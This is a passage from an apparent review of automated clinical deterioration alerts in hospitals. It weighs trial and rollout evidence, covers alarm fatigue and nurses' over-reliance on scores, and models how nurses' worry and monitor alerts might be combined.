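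In the second trial, the hospital sent the alerts to the mobile phone of a rapid response nurse who had no other patients and had to respond within 20 minutes (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*). The software monitored 4,731 patients on eight medical wards, and 571 triggered an alert. A computer decided at random whether the alert went to the nurse or to nobody.

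| | Alert sent (286 patients) | Alert hidden (285 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Average stay | 8.4 days | 9.4 days |
| Rapid response nurse phoned the patient's doctor | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| New antibiotics within 24 hours | 32.2% | 42.5% |

The alerts changed what staff did but not how many patients died or needed intensive care. The shorter stay could be a real effect, but it was a secondary outcome and the evidence is not strong (P = 0.038).

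The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. There were 21 deaths in one group and 22 in the other, and the confidence interval for the relative odds of death ran from about half to nearly double. A trial with a good chance of detecting a 16% reduction in deaths would need about 13,600 patients with alerts, nearly 24 times as many as this trial had. Staff also treated both groups on the same wards, so what they learned from one could have helped the other. Calls to the rapid response team on these wards had already risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, which left less room for improvement.

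The hidden alerts also show how accurate a monitor is when nobody acts on it. When staff do act on an alert, successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. The hospital had expected 75 alerts per 1,000 patients, 30 of them correct, for a positive predictive value of 40%. In the trial, 121 per 1,000 patients triggered an alert, and 18% of those whose alert was hidden went to intensive care. That is less than half the expected positive predictive value, and successful treatment in response to the alerts can't explain the difference.

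In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested CoMET, a display that shows how each patient's risk is changing, based on continuous heart and breathing monitoring as well as the patient's record. They randomised groups of beds on an 85-bed heart ward to have the display or not, and included 10,422 hospital visits. Staff received plenty of training, but nobody told them what to do when a risk score rose. The display made no difference to the primary outcome, which was time free of death, emergency intensive care transfer, intubation, cardiac arrest or emergency surgery.

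Staff still seem to have valued the display. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and tended to move sicker patients into them. The researchers removed these patients from the analysis when they moved, so the comparison was no longer strictly randomized. If the sickest patients ended up in display beds, the display would look less effective than it was. The researchers could not tell how much this had affected the result.

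In SCREEN, a large trial of electronic sepsis screening, mortality was lower with screening only after statistical adjustment. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days with screening, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.85, which would mean one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

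In a stepped-wedge trial, screening can reduce deaths even if the raw death rates with and without it are equal, because most patients without screening are admitted early in the trial and most with it are admitted late. Suppose the underlying death rate rose from 2.8% in the first half of the trial to 3.9% in the second, and that 20% of patients were screened in the first half and 80% in the second. If screening cut deaths by 15%, the raw rates would be 3.0% without it and 3.1% with it. Such a rise is plausible because the pandemic struck during the trial and hospitals turned some of the wards into intensive care units. But the estimated effect of screening depends on the adjustment for time, which is difficult when a pandemic reaches different wards at different times.

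### Kaiser's remote nurses

The best-known success outside randomised trials is the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that owns 21 hospitals. Kaiser deliberately hid the score from ward staff to spare them alarms. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it worked:

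1. Every hour, the software estimated each ward patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours and sent an alert if the risk was 8% or more.
2. A specially trained nurse working remotely read the patient's record.
3. If the alert seemed to matter, the remote nurse contacted the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who made a structured assessment and called the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor could start a rescue plan, ask for urgent palliative care, or both.
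5. The remote nurse kept checking on the patient and on whether staff had followed the procedure.

At its alert threshold, the software produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations. The hospitals had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock, with no patients of their own.

Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system with those who would have reached it at hospitals still waiting. They recalculated every score from old records so that alerts were defined the same way in both groups. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of 15,487 patients with the system died, compared with 20.4% of 28,462 without it. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to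 0.90). These figures include every death within 30 days, whatever happened to the patient first, whereas the CONCERN figures do not.

The researchers estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 26 patients with an alert. Across all ward patients, that is 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000. They also give a figure of 520 lives a year, but 3.0 per 1,000 of the 153,000 annual admissions they mention is about 460.

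Because Kaiser did not randomise the order in which most hospitals joined, something else could have caused the fall in deaths. Hospital mortality often falls for unrelated reasons. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which deaths were already falling when a rapid response system was introduced. In their own study, Escobar and colleagues adjusted for trends over time and also looked at patients who never reached the alert threshold. Those patients' risk of death fell by only 3%, which could be chance. A general improvement in care might have reduced their risk by more, although they had far fewer preventable deaths to begin with.

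The evidence is weakest on how the alert could have reduced deaths. The researchers found no clear differences in vital sign measurements, treatments or resuscitation decisions that could explain why fewer patients died. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but a referral should not itself prevent deaths. The researchers say they can't rule out that a broad change in hospital culture was responsible. Even if the mortality figures are right, it is doubtful that the alert caused the 460 fewer deaths a year.

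### Epic's scores in use

The Epic Deterioration Index is the most common automated monitor in American hospitals, and two studies have looked at what happened when staff acted on it. The index is a regression formula that uses vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. According to The Hospitalist, it predicts a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death.

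*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If a hospital sends an alert at a score of 60, a patient who peaks at 61 gets one and a patient who peaks at 59 does not, although the two are almost equally ill. A sudden drop in bad outcomes just above the threshold is therefore probably due to the response to the alert. The study covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. It reported that the chance of a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention.

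This design is stronger than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, but its result applies to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest ones. The outcome is also a problem because a nurse and doctor who treated the patient themselves after the alert had less reason to call the rapid response team. The missing call would count as a success even if the patient did no better.

At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the index had the opposite effect on calls because the hospitals sent the alerts directly to rapid response teams. Hospital leaders decided to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor after a validation phase, during which they also reduced the number of alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A score of 60 or more counts as red. RWJBarnabas later extended the approach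 to 11 hospitals, and *NEJM AI* published the results in 2026.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% and team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The raw figures give a 24% reduction in the odds of death, which became 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

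A comparison of high-risk patients before and after a rollout can be misleading if the monitor changes who counts as high-risk. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the rollout. Afterwards, nurses who know about the index take vital signs more often and catch brief abnormal readings, so another 240 patients reach the high-risk score of 60, and all of them survive. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (231 of 1,240), although the rollout has saved no lives. Risk adjustment should remove part of this effect. It is unknown whether this happened in New Jersey, but Kaiser's researchers could largely discount it because they found no important change in how often staff measured vital signs.

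The New Jersey researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the senior authors, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study can't separate the effects of these parts, so a hospital that bought the index but skipped the training would have little reason to expect the same result.

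The evidence that Epic's sepsis model saves lives is much weaker. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint, covers 101,138 hospital encounters in one health system, before and after clinicians could see the model's scores. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to the later ones without the scores. These models predicted that 1.82% of the later patients would die, and 1.21% did. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%, which is reassuring because sepsis alerts could lead doctors to overprescribe.

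A sepsis alert could not plausibly cut all hospital deaths by a third, since many patients die of something else. The drop in daily encounters suggests another explanation. The earlier period had 86,884 encounters in 445 days, or about 195 a day, and the later one had 14,254 in 128 days, or about 111 a day. Unless the hospitals suddenly became much quieter, the data captured a different mix of patients in the later period. That period also ended on 26 December, before the worst of winter. If the data left out patients still in hospital on that date, they would have lacked some of the longest and most serious stays.

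A more careful study examined whether responding quickly to a different sepsis alert, TREWS, mattered. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues compared patients with sepsis at five hospitals according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with a prompt confirmation. All the patients compared had alerts, so the study provides little evidence about whether having the alert is better than not having it. Clinicians may also confirm an alert faster when sepsis is obvious and easier to treat, or when the ward is quiet, and patients do better in both situations anyway.

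### Who received the alert and what they had to do

The systems differed in who received the warning and whether that person had to act on it.

| System | Who received it | Required response | Comparison | Deaths with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes-Jewish, first trial | Ward nurse | None beyond notification | Randomised | No difference |
| Barnes-Jewish, second trial | Rapid response nurse | Respond within 20 minutes | Patients randomised | 7.3% and 7.7% |
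| CoMET | Ward staff who looked at the display | None | Beds randomised | No change in combined outcome |
| CONCERN | All nurses and prescribers on the unit | None | Units randomised | 0.55% and 0.95% |
| Kaiser | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse, then doctor | Record review, assessment, follow-up | Hospitals joined in turn | 15.8% and 20.4% |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Assessment by the team | Before and after | 18.6% and 23.1% |

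(The CONCERN percentages cover all patients. Those for Barnes-Jewish, Kaiser and RWJBarnabas cover only patients whom the software had flagged.)

The simplest interpretation of the table is that a warning works when it goes to someone who has the time and the obligation to act. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas sent alerts to rapid response staff, while the displays and notifications that left the response to busy ward staff mostly failed. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier American study of an automated version of NEWS. Ward nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor intensive care transfers changed.

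The pattern also matches differences in study design, though. The trials that randomised individual patients or beds found no clear fall in deaths or other serious events. Neither of the studies that reported large benefits from rapid response teams was a randomised trial, although Kaiser chose the order of its first three hospitals at random. Trials that mix both groups on one ward tend to underestimate a benefit because staff apply what they learn from one patient to the next, while comparisons over time tend to overestimate it when care is improving anyway. The results of the second Barnes-Jewish trial, the only randomised test of alerts to a dedicated rapid response nurse, are compatible with no effect and with one as large as Kaiser's.

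CONCERN does not fit the pattern, because it had the largest reported effect even though, like CoMET, it was a passive display that did not tell ward staff what to do. Kaiser's system prevented deaths equal to about 5% of all deaths among its ward patients, while CONCERN reportedly cut the hazard of death across all patients on the unit by more than a third. Part of the difference may come from how the CONCERN researchers counted deaths.

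Another part may come from what the display told people, since a doctor is less likely to know about a nurse's extra checks than about abnormal vital signs. A randomised trial of an unrelated alert fits this idea. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that estimated a patient's risk of death from the electrical trace of their heart, which doctors can't easily do themselves, and sent a report and a warning to the patient's doctor. The trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, met its primary outcome.

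To test this explanation, researchers would have to show staff the same icon on two groups of units, with the icon based on nurses' charting and vital signs in one group and on vital signs alone in the other. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 0.95% of patients die under usual care, that a monitor based on vital signs cuts this by 16%, and that adding nurses' concern cuts the remaining deaths by 15%. To have a good chance of detecting the second reduction, the researchers would need about 80,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same unit. The CONCERN trial had fewer than 61,000 patients in total.

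## What constant alarms do to the people who watch

Several of the monitors that made no difference to patients sent their warnings to ward staff who were already hearing alarms from other equipment all day. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, oxygen and breathing, and sounds an alarm within seconds when a reading crosses a limit. A prediction model such as eCARTv5 uses data from the patient's record and sends alerts to a screen or phone. Responding to one of these alerts may mean reading the record and examining the patient, whereas a nurse can often dismiss a bedside alarm at a glance.

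Most research on alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response that follows many needless alarms, concerns bedside monitors.

### Counting the alarms

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counted every monitor alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. There were more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

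Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored traces and found that 88.8% were false. Toothbrushing can disturb the signal enough to look like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. One patient produced 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Leaving aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 were correct, and only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. The 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. An unchanged setting could also produce alarms for days. One patient whose heart rate hovered just above the limit of 130 set off an average of 211 alarms an hour during a six-day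 stay.

Newer counts from other kinds of unit are similar. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 340,000 were technical, meaning the monitor had lost its signal, for example because an electrode had come loose. At the two busier departments, this came to 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. In a Kenyan newborn unit, the median baby set off 9,993 oxygen alarms, and 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that in recent reviews up to 94% of intensive care alarms needed no action.

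General wards are quieter, but wearable monitors could change that. *From perception to response* (2026), a review of 32 studies, found that these monitors pick up abnormal readings that nurses miss on their rounds. Their effects on outcomes such as death were inconsistent, and the review lists the number of alerts among the main obstacles to using them.

### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Prediction alerts are much rarer than bedside alarms, but their number can rise sharply. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted an alert when a patient's score on the original Epic Sepsis Model reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after.

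Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. The 24 hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients, a drop of 35%. Even if none of the patients who were no longer there would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only from 9% to 14%. The total number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

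The later total works out at about 57 alerts per hospital per day, less than a third of the number of audible alarms from a single intensive care bed in San Francisco. Nurses still complained, probably because each alert took longer to deal with and came when they had no time to spare. The study didn't measure how many alerts were correct. Many may have been, but even a correct alert interrupts staff who already know the patient is very ill.

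### Matching the response to the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded either to all the alarms or to none.

Probability matching works badly when true and false alarms look alike. On the hypothetical ward, the score produces 107 alerts per 1,000 patient-shifts, of which 8 are true. Staff who matched their response rate to those odds would answer about 8 alerts without knowing which were true, and would reach an average of 0.6 patients who needed help. The score flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate, but only 6% of all those who deteriorate would get help in response to an alert.

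If staff behave like this, false alerts take up their time and also make them less likely to respond to true alerts. A monitor that finds fewer deteriorating patients but raises fewer false alerts could therefore help more patients. Joshi and colleagues ran their own model live on 2,625 patients in Wigan, in the north of England, and compared it with NEWS2. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it and shows how many deteriorating patients would get a response if staff matched perfectly.

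| Alert | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Deteriorations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% | 6% |
| Model, amber | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Model, red | 14% | 60% | 8% |

NEWS2 flagged the largest number of deteriorating patients but would rank last on predictive value. When the investigators extended the test to September 2025, the predictive values fell to 11% for NEWS2, 29% for amber and 39% for red.

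NEWS2 also gave repeated alerts for the same patients. Among its alerts for patients who later deteriorated, 29% came more than 84 hours before the deterioration. A nurse who has had alerts about the same patient for three and a half days has probably stopped expecting new information from them.

These figures are a worst case because they are based on nurses choosing at random which alarms to answer. Nurses know which patient is restless and which electrode keeps falling off, so they probably answer a larger share of the true alarms than of the false ones.

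### How long nurses take to respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm, and grouped the ward alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

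| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response times double from the top row to the bottom, which is the result people usually quote. The observed median is about the same in both rows, but the slowest quarter of responses in the bottom row took nearly an hour or longer. The bottom row has only 58 alarms, so a few nurses or patients could account for the delays.

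The study was also too small to adjust for workload. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier than her colleagues, or may have checked on the patient ten minutes ago and know the cause.

Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that in a larger study led by Bonafide, needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, though other factors did.

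| Faster | Minutes | Slower | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient's earlier alarms needed action | 5.5 | They did not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

Most of this looks like sensible triage. Nurses came sooner when the alarm was more likely to matter, and later when they had other patients or someone was already with the child. The slower responses of experienced nurses are harder to interpret. They may know which alarms can wait, or years of false alarms may have made them slower. The study looked back only two hours, so it couldn't detect a habit formed over years.

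The findings from the Swedish emergency departments are similar. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe alarms, and Johansson and colleagues estimate that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and the estimated increase was about 21 seconds. Acknowledging an alarm only means pressing a button, though. Hours with more alarms also tend to have more patients, so the 21-second increase could reflect workload.

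In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), a survey of intensive care staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles. In one of them, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review did not exclude articles for low quality, and much of its evidence is self-reported by nurses.

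*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A difference would be expected if exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, but the study had 70 participants and could easily have missed one. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that the strength of its link with the number of alarms is unknown.

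Some of the harm is clear. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a well-known American hospital, where monitors sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

### When the score outweighs the nurse

Early warning scores interrupt nurses less than monitors do, but they affect how nurses work and how doctors listen to nurses. Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 45 nurses at six Danish hospitals for *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*. The nurses found the scores useful. A rise from 3 to 8 gave them an argument any doctor would understand, and doctors used the scores to decide whom to see first.

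Relying on the score worked against nurses when a patient worried them but the score was low. A surgical nurse described phoning a doctor about an unstable patient and being asked for the score. She said a 2 made the problem sound less dangerous than a 6 would have. Other nurses said the rules required them to phone about high scores that didn't concern them, which they felt wasted everyone's time.

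Some nurses felt they were breaking the rules even when they measured a patient's vital signs more often than the protocol required. They were mistaken, because the protocol sets only a minimum, but their reaction shows how a score can discourage the extra checks that worried nurses make. Three of the six groups worked at hospitals testing a version of NEWS that let staff lower the score by up to 4 points or raise it by up to 6. These nurses liked being able to pass on their concern to the next shift as a number, but they too had mixed feelings about departing from the calculated score.

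*Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* (Galiano, Moreno Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) summarises 17 interviews at a hospital in the south of England. Nurses there had less room to adapt a protocol once an electronic system tracked whether they followed it. The system saved them work, but some covertly resisted it in ways the researchers thought made patients less safe. Managers who see only the electronic data might mistake this resistance for compliance.

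### Trusting a quiet monitor

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence. With a deterioration monitor, it would mostly take the form of false reassurance. On the hypothetical ward, most alerts are false, but when there is no alert, the patient is fine in 891 of 893 cases. Staff who learn from experience will come to doubt the alerts and feel reassured when there are none.

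That trust is reasonable for almost every patient, but not for the two whom the score misses, and a nurse's worry matters most for them. To call for help, the nurse has to trust her own impression over a low score, even though low scores have nearly always been right.

Langkjaer and colleagues cite earlier reviews warning that nurses may rely on the score instead of their own assessment and so recognise deterioration later. The nurses in their own focus groups said that neither the score nor clinical judgement was enough alone, and most were confident that they could spot a deteriorating patient. But the focus groups could not test the reviews' warning, because nurses who have lost this skill may not know it.

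Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described over-reliance more specifically. They said inexperienced colleagues connected patients to monitors without asking themselves what they wanted to find out, and that taking patients off a monitor felt like a bigger decision than leaving them on. Several warned against "getting stuck in numbers".

These interviews show that staff worry about over-reliance, but not how often a wrong score changes what a nurse does. To measure that, researchers would have to give nurses the same cases with a correct score, a misleading score or no score, and compare their decisions. Measuring skill loss would take longer, because the same nurses would have to judge patients unaided before and after months of working with a monitor.

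Experiments of this kind with doctors who read scans alongside software would apply only partly to nurses. The doctor and the software work from the same image, so a doctor who disagrees has no extra facts. A ward nurse can touch the patient's hands and ask how he feels, which gives her better grounds for overruling a score. But she gets this information only if she goes to see him, and a low score may make her think she doesn't need to.

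Skill loss could be a greater danger for new nurses, who may never acquire the skill. The Danish nurses thought the "clinical gaze", their term for assessing a patient by sight, touch and hearing, took years to develop. A nurse who always sees the score before she sees the patient gets less practice at forming her own view, and never learns how often it would have been right.

### Whether worry wears out

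Nurses report worry far less often than monitors sound alarms, and they are more often right. Mayo Clinic nurses rarely flagged a deterioration, and reviewers confirmed about three quarters of the flags. On the Philadelphia ward, only one monitor alarm in a hundred needed action. If doctors respond to each kind of warning about as often as it proves correct, they should take most worried nurses seriously. A nurse can also explain what she has seen and answer questions, so the doctor doesn't have to guess whether she is right.

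Worry depends on a nurse who is also hearing all the other alarms. In one of the busier Swedish departments, a nurse hears an alarm about every three and a half minutes, and she is unlikely to notice that a patient has stopped talking while she is going to reattach someone else's electrode. In Bråberg and colleagues' review, 86.9% of the nurses in one survey said that alarms interfered with their ability to work, and most nurses in another study described feeling indifferent when alarms kept repeating. That indifference probably sometimes extends to the patients.

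Nurses may also adjust their calls to how doctors respond. If a doctor asks for the score whenever a nurse phones about a patient who looks wrong, she may start waiting until the score is high enough. The Ontario nurses who hesitated to call were already doing this to some extent. Monitoring equipment logs every alarm that nobody answers, so hospitals can detect when staff stop responding, but they have no record of a worry that a nurse keeps to herself unless it shows in her charting.

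Relatives can stay quiet for a different reason. In Bonafide's larger study, nurses took nearly twice as long to respond to alarms when family were in the child's room, possibly because they expected a parent to call out if something was wrong. A parent who doesn't know the nurse is counting on them may assume that an alarm nobody answers can't be serious.

Nurses' worry could also lose its advantage if hospitals collect many more reports of it. As calls under Martha's Rule increased, the share that identified a deterioration seems to have fallen. A form that every nurse must complete on every shift, or an icon that turns yellow whenever someone charts more than usual, would make concern another alert for staff to respond to or ignore.

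## Designing human oversight of an automated monitor

A hospital that uses both an automated monitor and nurses' worry must decide which patients to visit when the two disagree. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of every 10,000 patient-shifts include a deterioration. The monitor has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Nurses' worry has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%, so its likelihood ratio is about 17, close to the Mayo Clinic's figure for strong worry.

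Nurses' worry and the monitor's alerts are independent given the patient's state. Among deteriorating patients, nurses are as likely to worry about those the monitor misses as about those it flags, and a false alarm from the monitor doesn't change how likely they are to worry about a patient who is fine.

| Monitor | Nurse | Deteriorates | Does not | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Worried | 30 | 30 | 50% |
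| Alert | Not worried | 30 | 960 | 3% |
| No alert | Worried | 20 | 267 | 7% |
| No alert | Not worried | 20 | 8,643 | 0.2% |

The hospital could respond to one signal, to either, or only to both together.

| Staff respond to | Responses | Deteriorations found | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 1,050 | 60 | 6% |
| Worry only | 347 | 50 | 14% |
| Either | 1,337 | 80 | 6% |
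| Both together | 60 | 30 | 50% |

Responding to either a nurse's worry or a monitor alert finds 80 deteriorations, compared with 60 for the monitor alone, and the positive predictive value stays at 6%. Responding only when both are present finds just 30, but half of those visits are to a patient who is getting worse. A hospital can therefore send staff to every patient flagged by either signal, starting with those flagged by both.

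Real signals are probably less independent than these. In the Toronto study, clinicians and the model together flagged 49% of the patients who deteriorated, almost exactly what independence would predict. But they also shared about four false alarms, when independence would predict about one. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some patients who don't deteriorate seem ill by both measures.

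### When the nurse copies the monitor

The gain from adding a nurse's worry disappears if she looks at the monitor first and worries exactly when it alerts. Doctors who respond to either signal then find the same 60 deteriorations they would have found with the monitor alone, and they learn nothing from her agreement.

Partial copying is also harmful. In the next table, the nurse copies the monitor's output in some patient-shifts and uses her own judgement in the rest.

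| Shifts in which she copies | Found by either signal | Predictive value when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50% |
| One in ten | 78 | 21% |
| Half | 70 | 8% |
| All | 60 | 6% |

If the nurse copies the monitor's judgment on one shift in ten, only two more deteriorations go unnoticed, but the value of agreement between nurse and monitor falls by more than half. The monitor raises 990 false alerts, and if she endorses a tenth of them, that is 99, more than the 30 or so she would have agreed with by chance.

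A nurse may also let the monitor overrule her only when its score is low, and not report her worry. Her agreement with an alert is then as informative as before, but the 20 deteriorations that only she would have found go unreported, and a hospital that audited only its alerts would not notice.

### Help without the score's agreement

Nurses should be able to summon help on worry alone, and nobody should refuse a call because the patient's score is low. The best evidence for this comes from Dutch surgical wards, where more than half of the calls about patients with normal vital signs led to necessary interventions. This evidence is moderate at best, because it comes from a single hospital without a comparison group and the nurses called about only one worry in ten.

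The main objection is the number of calls. Worry without an alert produces 287 extra responses in the example, or 14 for every additional deterioration found. A hospital with 500 occupied beds and three shifts a day has 10,000 patient-shifts in under a week, so it would have about 43 extra responses a day. Few rapid response teams could make that many visits. Worry alone should usually bring one person first, such as an outreach nurse or the ward doctor, who can then call the others. A nurse who thinks there is no time for that should still be able to call the whole team.

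A nurse's lack of worry should not cancel an alert, though it is a good reason to see the patient later. Patients with an alert and an unworried nurse have a 3% risk, 13 times that of patients with neither an alert nor a worried nurse.

RWJBarnabas wrote a formal guideline for the Epic Deterioration Index after physicians asked for one, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It tells staff that such tools should add to their assessments, not replace them. A nurse at 3 am would get more use from a rule that she may call the team even when the index is only 10.

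### Recording worry before showing the score

The record system could ask the nurse to rate her worry from 0 to 4 when she first opens a patient's chart each shift, before it displays the monitor's score, so that the score doesn't influence her rating. The main argument for this order is that a rating copied from the score would add no information. The Mayo, Dutch and Belgian studies did not compare nurses who had seen a score with nurses who hadn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

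Columbia University summarises interviews with 17 clinicians about software that predicts deterioration. The interviews give some indirect support for having clinicians form their own impression before they see the score. One reason they trusted a prediction was that it agreed with their own impression, which is a sensible test unless they had already seen the score and it had shaped that impression.

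The nurse's judgment can't be completely separate from the system's score, because she takes the vital signs. The system can hide the score, but she still knows that the patient is breathing 28 times a minute. The system should never delay an urgent alert until someone has filled in a form.

The rule also adds charting. Entering one worry rating per patient per shift takes seconds, but because the answer is usually 0, nurses may start entering 0 automatically. Most strong worry at the Mayo Clinic arose during shifts, so nurses would need to be able to change the rating at any time. The system should record whether the monitor's score was already on the screen when they did.

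### Sending alerts to someone who can act

In studies of deployed systems, most of the large reported benefits came where alerts went to staff whose job was to respond, though those studies were also less rigorous. Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina tried sending alerts to ward nurses and to dedicated responders. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, an automated NEWS alert caused significant alarm fatigue among ward nurses and did not reduce deaths or unexpected intensive care transfers.

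Since May 2025, a new model at Duke University Hospital has estimated each step-down patient's risk over the next 12 hours and paged the charge nurse of a separate response team when it is high. (Step-down units are for patients who need closer watching than on an ordinary ward.) At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who gets the page follows a set procedure:

1. She reads the patient's record and makes a brief assessment at the bedside.
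2. If the patient is actively deteriorating, she calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician.
3. If she is only concerned, she tells the doctor on call and the bedside nurse.
4. In either case she adds the patient to her rounds for the next 24 hours and writes a note.

Duke has not yet published patient outcomes, so its experience is better evidence against sending alerts to busy nurses than for sending them to a response team.

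A separate responder also means the bedside nurse doesn't need to see the score, as at Kaiser, so she can't base her own judgment on it. The responder can ask her whether she is worried, and why, before mentioning the alert. But the hospital must pay for nurses who have no patients of their own, and small hospitals may have nobody to spare at night.

The responder should also learn why the score is high. RWJBarnabas puts the main reason in the text message. Duke's page gives the patient's bed, the risk level and the time, and the institute plans to add the clinical problems behind the score. If the score rose because a worried nurse checked the patient's breathing more often, a responder who knows this can avoid counting the nurse's worry twice.

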